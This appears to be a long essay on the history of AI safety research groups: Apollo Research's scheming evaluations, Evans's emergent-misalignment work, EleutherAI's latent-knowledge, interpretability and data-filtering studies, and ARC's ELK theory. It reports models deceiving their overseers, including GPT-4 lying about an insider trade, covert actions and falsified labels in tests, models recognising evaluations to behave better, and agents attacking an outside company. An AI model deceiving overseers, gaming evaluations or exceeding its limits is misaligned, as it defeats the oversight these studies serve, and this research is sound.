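The group's success on social media raises the worry that researchers will favour results that are easy to summarise over those that matter more. At least one result was clearly simplified. The group had finetuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a large following, wrote that such training was apparently enough to "completely flip the alignment of GPT-4o". Evans described the effect more modestly, as appearing only when the questions and answers looked like the training data.

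Popularity can also lead researchers to keep using a rough method. Others adopted the eight questions and the automated scoring because they wanted comparable results. In the Forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, researchers applied the usual method to a small model that they had finetuned on several harmless real-life datasets, and the model appeared to show emergent misalignment too. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the method had counted several types of response that did not really fit the definition.

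These corrections were possible partly because the result was popular and the materials were public. The same faults in an obscure paper might have gone uncorrected for years. There is also little sign that Evans's group has stopped doing work that is hard to summarise in a tweet, as it has continued to publish on multi-step reasoning and introspection.

The bias probably has more influence on what other people read and follow up. Emergent misalignment was discovered by accident and later published in *Nature*, while "Taken out of context" is still a preprint. The newer result was a real discovery and deserved follow-up, but its fame is poor evidence that it matters more than the earlier paper. Conditional misalignment may be the most useful finding in this line of work for a developer, because it means a model can pass the usual tests after an apparent fix and still be unsafe.

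## Whom does Apollo Research write for?

Apollo Research writes mainly for the government officials and frontier lab staff who make decisions about frontier models. Many of its findings appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to report tests and known risks. It still posts on the Forum, where its subject comes from, and has also written interpretability papers for academic conferences.

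### From deceptive alignment to scheming

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors set out the idea behind Apollo in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they published both as a preprint and as a series of Forum posts. They considered a model that ends up with a different goal from the one its developers are training it to pursue. Such a model could have a strategic reason to behave well during training, which they called deceptive alignment. They thought this required three conditions:

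1. The model's goal extends beyond the current round of training.
2. The model understands that training will change it if it performs badly.
3. The model expects this threat to end at some point, perhaps on release.

The model then protects its goal by behaving well until it can act on that goal. Such a model would pass an ordinary safety check, as Alex does in Cotra's story, so the idea is hard to test.

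Seven researchers signed the Apollo Research launch post, which is tagged "Deceptive Alignment", on the Forum in May 2023. They planned to break deception into components and prerequisites that they could test separately, while colleagues worked on interpretability. In the job advertisement *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, the organisation said it did both because it expected that studying a model's internals as well as its behaviour would give stronger assurance than studying behaviour alone.

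The plan to test prerequisites separately was only partly successful. In August 2024, Apollo reported results for GPT-4o on 14 tasks that covered scheming capabilities, self-awareness and reasoning about what others believe. The model did well at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poorly when it had to use such reasoning as an agent. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. In July 2025, Apollo reported a useful negative result in a research note on its own site. Its tests of prerequisites had limited power to predict the results of its direct tests.

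Apollo now mostly uses the word "scheming", by which it means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. In its scheming evaluations, Apollo places a model in a simulated task where the model's goal conflicts with what its developers or users want, and records whether it covertly works against them. In the best-known tests, from 2024, the model got the goal from the material it was given. Those tests provided little evidence about whether training would give a model such a goal, which is the most disputed part of the original argument.

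The definition of scheming has since become narrower. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks whether models ever try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control mechanisms. Apollo chose this wording because people had used "scheming" to mean different things.

### A trading demonstration for a summit

Apollo's first widely reported result was a demonstration for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Hobbhahn described it in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

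Apollo's researchers had GPT-4 act as a trading agent at an invented investment firm, where it could look up market information, buy and sell shares, and write to its manager. The firm was doing badly, the manager was demanding better results, and the model's search for promising trades had failed. A colleague then told the model about an unannounced merger. The manager had already made clear that insider trading was unacceptable.

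GPT-4 made the trade about three-quarters of the time. When it did, it nearly always gave its manager some other reason for the purchase. If the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no. GPT-4 made the trade less often when the pressure was reduced or when it was explicitly told not to engage in insider trading.

The main point of the demonstration was that GPT-4 deceived without being trained or told to. But the researchers had built the scenario to make the trade tempting, and they presented the result as proof that such behaviour can occur, without estimating how often it does in practice. The result also falls well short of deceptive alignment, because nothing in the experiment suggested a hidden goal left over from training. GPT-4 was doing its assigned job of making money for the firm, and lied about how it had done so.

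The story was easy for non-specialists to follow. Apollo Research says that the BBC and Bloomberg covered its 2023 work and that the work was presented before the US Senate. The paper was also selected for a talk at an ICLR workshop.

### Where the findings appear

| Outlet | Example | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | A 2025 study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme | Researchers at companies and universities |
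| Apollo's site, sometimes copied to LessWrong | An argument for letting outsiders assess models during training | Alignment researchers |
| System cards | 18 entries from August 2024 to October 2026 | Developers, their customers and officials |
| Summits and policy papers | The trading demonstration | Governments |

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the system-card entries. Thirteen concern OpenAI models, three concern Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind and Meta have one each.

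Apollo also works directly for governments. Apollo says it had a contract with Britain's AI Safety Institute to develop tests for deception, and it mentioned the French AI Action Summit of February 2025 in an update (Apollo Research, 2024). Its policy papers tend to use technical findings to support requests. In May 2026, for example, Apollo argued that outside testers need access to models' internals because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

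The interpretability papers were the part of Apollo's work most clearly aimed at conferences. One, which NeurIPS accepted in 2024, concerned sparse dictionaries, which describe a model's internal activity as a mixture of a few features from a long list. Researchers usually train a dictionary to reproduce the activity as closely as possible, including details that hardly affect the model's output. Dan Braun and his co-authors instead trained theirs to minimise

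KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖c‖₁

where y is the model's normal prediction and ŷ is its prediction when the dictionary's version replaces the original activity. KL measures how much the two predictions differ, and the second term penalises using many features at once. The resulting dictionaries explained more of the model's performance with fewer active features. A companion paper was less successful. Its method helped with small models for arithmetic and image recognition but made little difference with language models. In 2025 another Apollo team brought the two halves of the original plan together by training a simple detector on a model's internal activity. The detector caught at least 95 per cent of deceptive answers in its tests, including some from the trading scenario, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations. The team still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

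### What a system card gives and costs

A system card reaches the people who can still change the model. In spring 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing that version, and Anthropic published the advice in the system card and released a later version. A conference paper on the same findings would have come out months after the release decision.

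The tester also gets material that outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some testers, the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought is particularly valuable to Apollo because it can help distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake.

In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications to OpenAI, which checks them for confidentiality and accuracy and must approve them in writing. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by such a clause could not freely tell readers what conditions it worked under.

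Apollo often has very little time to test a model. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had three days with a near-final version, and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41 to 51 per cent of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

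In February 2026 Apollo went further and declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In Apollo's first tests, the model had shown so much awareness of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without new experiments, which would have taken too long. Refusing is sensible in such a case, but a partial or refused assessment is easy to overlook in a system card. A reader who sees only that Apollo tested a model may assume Apollo found it safe.

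Money also complicates the question of whom Apollo writes for. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. Apollo is now a public benefit corporation with investors, and it is building tools to monitor AI coding agents. It intends to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which include the kind of company it tests. Apollo had long planned to become a public benefit corporation. Manifund's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a fundraising page from 2023, already mentions making the change within a year.

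Apollo Research has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first seat. The second will exist only when the board grows from three members to six, so for now the other two directors can outvote him.

### When the model recognises the test

Apollo and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

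The models' chains of thought often included statements that they might be in a test, which could have explained part of the improvement, so the researchers checked whether this awareness affected behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) told a FAR.AI audience that removing the awareness made covert actions more common and adding it made them less common. He reported awareness rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models given more reinforcement learning (training by reward).

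The study is convincing evidence that awareness distorts the scores, but it can't show by how much, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Safety training isn't the only likely source of this awareness. In a study that Apollo describes as joint work, OpenAI found that this kind of reasoning increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve capabilities.

By October 2026, Apollo had asked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, and the model had written "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but its awareness of being evaluated made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real.

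### Are the scenarios too contrived?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. They thought scheming researchers risked repeating these mistakes and lacked a strong theory of what they were trying to measure.

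The trading demonstration is open to this criticism. Its designers combined a failing firm, a demanding manager and a valuable tip, and GPT-4 may have continued the story as such stories usually go. A rate of three-quarters under those conditions is almost no evidence of how often the model would deceive somebody who asked for help with a spreadsheet.

Apollo largely accepts this limit. It calls its scenarios stress tests in "non-typical environments" and often reports what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. If a model cannot scheme even when the situation encourages it, that is some reassurance about situations that encourage it less. Apollo used roughly this reasoning in December 2025, when it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming.

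This defence was stronger when models were less capable. In Apollo's more recent tests, models get near-perfect scores on some sabotage tasks, so developers increasingly have to rely on evidence about what models choose to do. Contrived scenarios provide poor evidence of this. A model might misbehave because the scenario reads like a thriller, or behave well because it looks like a test, and developers can't tell from the score alone whether either happened.

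Apollo has responded by asking to study models in the situations where developers train and use them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses as its main example an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose well before the finished model existed, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

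### Working inside OpenAI

In September 2026 several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part, which was to send six people for four months. They would examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

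| | Testing before release | Embedded pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three days for GPT-6 Astra | Four months |
| Material | A near-final model, sometimes with its chain of thought | Selected models from different stages of training, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Publication | OpenAI approves it in writing | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
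| Openness about conditions | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts treat the terms as confidential | Apollo may explain its limits in public |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. The rules on conversations with employees are stricter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

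The other assessors have different jobs, and one has different readers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with findings for the company and the public. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Critics quickly objected that this was not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

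By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision still under discussion. Apollo had already said that the agreed terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

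The two sides were still negotiating, so the final scope could be wider. If the scope stays as Meinke described it, Apollo could answer at most part of its first question, about training, and would have little basis for concluding how OpenAI's models behave in internal use. Under the older terms, outsiders might never have learned of such a restriction.

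## How did EleutherAI test forum ideas in the open?

In its volunteer years, EleutherAI was a Discord server with no formal membership, and anyone could watch its work online. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a member usually started a project by running the first experiments alone, then recruited helpers in the public channels and asked for time on shared computers once the plan was clear. Larger projects got their own channel, which other members could read like a newsletter. Almost all discussion was in writing, so newcomers could search it and catch up.

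Phang and colleagues report that people on EleutherAI's Discord readily shared half-tested guesses and negative results, which they attribute partly to the server's lighthearted tone. Evans's group, by contrast, usually shares its work only once it is finished, and Redwood left most of its disappointing interpretability results unpublished. Phang and colleagues were describing their own organisation, and they give anecdotes rather than a comparison with closed teams.

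EleutherAI also acknowledged the drawbacks of its open approach. Other researchers could take an idea from a public channel and publish it first, so EleutherAI sometimes cited its own tweets to show that it had the idea earlier. Nobody could check every conversation for dangerous information, a risk MIRI handled by keeping results internal by default. Volunteers also lost interest or delivered work late.

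By early 2023, many core members had left to take jobs or start companies, and most contributors could not keep up serious research while working full-time. EleutherAI therefore became a nonprofit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began doing research full-time. According to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, the new leaders, including Stella Biderman, planned more work on alignment and interpretability. At the start of December 2026, EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The server is still open, though beginners are asked mainly to observe.

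### Alice and Bob

One of the institute's first alignment papers, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), addressed a problem from ARC. In a 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu had asked how to find out what a model knows when people can neither trust its answers nor check them, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. To study it, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made models that knew the right answer but gave a wrong one.

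The researchers finetuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 46. On another task, he decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". The researchers chose these errors because they wanted plausible mistakes rather than random noise. With 12 tasks and eight base models, they produced 96 "quirky" models.

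They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A probe multiplies each number in one layer by a weight and adds up the results to score how likely a statement is to be true. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had merely learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes.

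The researchers measured accuracy by how often a probe scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared each probe with a floor, based on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, based on Alice's:

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap between them. When the researchers trained and tested the probes on questions of every difficulty, the best one recovered 89 per cent. The models evidently still represented the right answer internally while answering as Bob.

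The main comparison between methods had a less expected result. People can't label answers they can't check, so a probe that needs no labels seems ideal. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had introduced one, called contrast-consistent search. It looks for a direction in the model's activity along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should if the direction represents truth.

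| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between the average activity for true and false statements | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, including Bob's | 15% |

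Access to more questions made the unlabelled method's results much worse, though it should have been the method's great advantage. However, the method rarely switched from tracking the truth to tracking Bob, as labelled probes sometimes did in the later layers. The researchers avoided most of these switches by choosing the earliest layer in which a probe did nearly as well as in its best layer, judging only by the kind of questions it had trained on.

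Results varied a lot around the averages. The best method recovered from 40 per cent of the gap, on science questions, to 92 per cent, excluding two tasks on which Bob's and Alice's scores were too close for a useful comparison. When the researchers varied the style of the prompts for one model, contrast-consistent search fell from 67 per cent to about zero, while the best labelled probe barely changed.

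Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unreliable answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. However, the prompt for every untruthful answer included Bob's name, so a real case without such a marker could be harder to detect.

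### The part of the problem that remains

Alice makes the problem easier than the one ARC posed, because the model has a truthful mode and the researchers know when it is in that mode, so they can train a probe there. An appendix to the paper describes a worse case, in which a model never tracks the truth, but its answers match the truth wherever people can check. A probe trained on checked answers could then learn to predict what people would believe. It would look just as accurate on questions people can check, but could fail on the ones they can't. Deceptive alignment is one way this could happen, and the experiment doesn't test it.

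The knowledge was also unusually accessible because the models had been finetuned on correct answers as Alice, and the usual finetuning method changed only a small part of each model. The researchers judged difficulty by measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum, and they had the answers even to the "hard" questions. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that their models generally couldn't produce anything that people would struggle to evaluate.

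Their models and data have still been useful to others. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as a benchmark, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the study as background for a different approach, which trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one knows. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity with tools that included sparse autoencoders, another method EleutherAI has worked on.

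### From an unfinished report to a conference paper

Many neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, though interpretability researchers would like each to stand for one. Anthropic had suggested an explanation called superposition, in which a model may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once.

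In December 2022, researchers at Conjecture, a company that EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy had helped to start, posted a possible way to recover the features. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a small network that converts a model's activity into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list. Training minimises

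‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction and c is the longer list. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. Apollo's later sparse dictionaries replaced that term and kept the second.

The Conjecture team tested the idea on artificial data generated from twice as many known features as there were dimensions. To the researchers' slight surprise, the network found the features themselves as well as rebuilding the data, even when it had up to eight times as many slots as there were features. On a small language model, where nobody knew the true features, the results looked different enough to need further experiments. The team published anyway so that others could build on the work in parallel, and warned that the report was not a "polished research product".

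The team then had little time for the project. A Forum post in April 2023, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, describes its contents as "very small and scrappy". A mostly new group took the next big step that September with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which lists EleutherAI as an affiliation for its three lead authors. The last author, Lee Sharkey, had led the interim report and was by then at Apollo.

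They applied the method mainly to two small EleutherAI models. To judge whether a feature made sense, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples of text that activated it, then checked how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. The features scored better on average than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Individual scores were often modest. Of the first five features in one layer, the best scored 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one scored below zero.

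The researchers also tested what the features did. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s". In the task from Redwood's circuit study, a model has to work out who receives an object. The researchers could change its answer by editing fewer features than a standard method required. ICLR accepted the paper for 2024, and the proceedings list it under Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Anthropic had been working on the same approach independently and published a similar result on a one-layer model soon after the preprint.

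This is probably the best argument in this history for sharing unfinished work. The original team had a promising result but no time to develop it, and other people finished the work within nine months. A closed team with the same priorities might have left it unfinished.

### How researchers regard the method in 2026

The method became very popular, then disappointed many people who had hoped it would explain whole models. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on it. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct safety uses. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of the team's work on models that recognise tests, where the technique that worked was subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another.

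Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They recommend starting with an ordinary labelled probe when researchers already know what they want to detect. In one comparison of ways to control which language a model writes in, a simple direction in the model's activity scored 84.5, and a version based on sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues think sparse autoencoders are more worthwhile when researchers don't know what they are looking for, or want one list of features for many questions.

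Anthropic's position is similar. Its *Circuits Updates* from June 2026 still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had introduced a method that turns a model's activity into text, partly because the output of the older tools is hard to read. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's team had shifted its main effort from decomposing models completely to work that could help safety within about 18 months.

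### Pythia and the evaluation harness

Cunningham and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on models from Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released in 2023 in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Sparse autoencoders went from breakthrough to one tool among several in about three years, but the Pythia models remain useful because researchers can study them with any method. EleutherAI also published copies of the models saved during training and the order of the training data, so researchers can find out when a model learned something and what data it had just been trained on.

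Six of the eight base models in the quirky study were also from Pythia, and Mallen and colleagues used Pythia models to rate the difficulty of some questions. Conjecture had trained its small language model on part of the Pile, EleutherAI's 800-gigabyte collection of text. Researchers could not have run any of these experiments through OpenAI's interface to GPT-3, which did not expose the model's internal activity.

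EleutherAI's evaluation harness is a shared program that runs many standard tests in the same way, so that the results are comparable. Otherwise, two teams can get different scores for the same model just by wording the questions differently or marking the answers by different rules. EleutherAI calls the harness the standard tool for measuring open models.

Tools like these can have more influence than any one paper, since they make hundreds of other papers easier to produce. It is harder to say how much of that benefit goes to safety. EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models, but a download count doesn't measure how people used them. Companies also release open models now, and Mallen and colleagues used two of these alongside Pythia. Pythia's advantage is its unusually complete record of training, which matters most to people who study how models learn.

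### Does open release speed up the wrong things?

Anyone who can study a model can also build on it, including people with no interest in safety. Leahy had once accepted a version of this objection. In 2019 he made his own copy of GPT-2, then decided not to release it after people at MIRI argued that it would set a bad precedent. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI to copy GPT-3 in public.

EleutherAI replied in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, written while that project was under way. The group argued that some important safety research needs direct access to large models, and that models the size of GPT-3 were safe enough to study because GPT-3 had existed for a while without catastrophe. The research in this section supports the need for access more than the need for size. The sparse autoencoder paper relied mainly on models with 70 and 410 million parameters, whereas EleutherAI's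 largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion.

EleutherAI also claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that making a known design bigger worked. It argued that if volunteers with donated computers could copy the model, any well-funded organisation could too, and several already had. This is convincing for well-funded organisations, but a free model makes the most difference to people who couldn't have built one. EleutherAI dismissed that risk by guessing that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause nearly all the harm. On disinformation, it compared language models to Photoshop and argued that society had to learn to cope because the technology couldn't be hidden for long.

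In the post, EleutherAI does rule out releasing a model with, say, a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, so the limit gives no guidance about models that developers were likely to build soon.

The reply has held up fairly well for the models. They were weaker than the best private models when they came out, and companies have since released much stronger open ones. The reply is less convincing for the tools, which the post doesn't discuss. Training code, text collections and a standard set of tests are as useful to a company building a product as to a safety researcher, and they stay useful as models improve. EleutherAI has probably sped up both product development and safety research, and nobody has good figures on which it sped up more.

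### Removing knowledge before release

In its later research, EleutherAI took the risk of open models more seriously. Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can finetune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start.

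For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the data. The simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 terms linked to biological threats, which removed around a tenth of the text. A less strict version passed those documents to a small classifier and removed only those it also flagged. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required. The best combination brought scores on a test of relevant biology close to chance, with no notable loss of general ability.

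The team then tried to undo the protection by finetuning the models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Another safeguard, added after training, failed after a little finetuning on harmful material, and even on ordinary Wikipedia text.

The result also bears on the worry behind *Connecting the Dots*, that a model might reconstruct deleted knowledge from scattered hints. These models apparently didn't do this much, though larger ones might. But when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so filtering protects much less if a user connects the model to a search engine.

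O'Brien also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which set out in March 2026 what researchers still need to solve. EleutherAI now runs a programme with FAR.AI on making open models safer during their initial training. One difficulty is building filters that catch nearly all hazardous material without discarding a lot of legitimate science. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers funding for work on this problem and cites the 2025 study.

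## Why do theory groups publish so few formal papers?

The groups described so far mostly tested arguments on existing models. Theory groups want alignment methods that would still work on systems far more capable than today's, so they may learn little from experiments on current models. For example, ARC, which posed the problem that EleutherAI tested with its quirky models, has published much more on its own blog than in conferences or journals.

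### The diamond in the vault

The main example in ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls the locks and alarms, and predicts what will happen if it takes a series of actions. Its owners watch the diamond through a camera and train the system to choose actions that keep the diamond in view. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have predicted the theft, but the owners would still see a diamond.

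To find out whether the diamond is really there, the owners could train a "reporter", an extra piece of network that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions. But they can check its answers only in cases they understand themselves. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge would do well in those cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. After the theft, the second kind would report that the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example in which someone asks such a model for a superintelligent insight and is told that all problems are their outgroup's fault.

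ARC looked for a solution by playing a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would fail. A few rounds go roughly like this:

1. The builder trains the reporter on questions that people can answer reliably. The breaker replies that it might learn to predict people's answers.
2. The builder penalises complicated reporters, because predicting a person's beliefs requires a detailed model of human thought. The breaker replies that the system may understand the world in such unfamiliar terms that translating its knowledge is even more complicated.
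3. The builder gives people AI assistants, so that they can label harder cases correctly. The breaker describes a theft that would fool them anyway.

The breaker only has to give a plausible story of how a method could fail. In *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, ARC explains that this lets it reject most algorithms without building them. It admits that it may therefore miss methods that would work because of some structure in realistic models. These stories are also hard to publish formally, because they are neither experiments nor proofs that a method must fail.

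The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released the report as a Google document and described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty, according to *ARC's first technical report*. It then invited readers to propose training strategies. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy, and ARC planned to publish summaries of the entries with counterexamples. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000. One winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC and now leads its research with Christiano. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes, none larger than $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions.

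### How to estimate something you can't prove

ARC's next major publication was about mathematics. If researchers could explain why a model normally produces a good-looking result, they might notice when it produces one for a different reason, such as a picture placed in front of the camera. A complete proof about a large neural network is probably out of reach, so ARC studied the looser reasoning mathematicians use to make good guesses.

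Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, started from a simple rule. If you know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, assume that they are independent and multiply:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

You then correct the estimate whenever you find a connection. One of their examples is twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. The rule therefore predicts that both *x* and *x* + 2 will be prime about once in 191 numbers. For a range of 100,000 numbers, the estimate changes like this:

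| What you take into account | Expected twin primes |
|---|---|
| Nothing; treat the two numbers as unrelated | 524 |
| If *x* is odd, so is *x* + 2, which doubles its chance of being prime | 1,048 |
| If 3 does not divide *x*, it is more likely than usual to divide *x* + 2 | 786 |
| The same is true of 5 | 737 |
| The same is true of every larger prime | 692 |

The correction for 3 multiplies the estimate by ¾. Two-thirds of all numbers are not multiples of 3, but if *x* is not a multiple of 3, the chance that *x* + 2 isn't one either is only one-half, and ½ ÷ ⅔ is ¾. Together, the corrections raise the original estimate by about 30 per cent. Adding up the corrected estimates for all numbers below one million gives about 8,250 pairs, and the true count is 8,169.

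The rule can also fail badly. It predicts 524 pairs in which *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime, but there are none, because one of the two numbers is always even. Any such estimate could change completely when somebody notices a new connection.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn this kind of reasoning into a program, which they called a heuristic estimator. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. They listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. They knew of no program with all six, so the paper leaves open whether any estimator can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting bad ones.

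ARC continued this work in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. ARC had done most of the work in 2023, according to its *Research update*. Neyman also covered the subject in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

### Rare outputs and random networks

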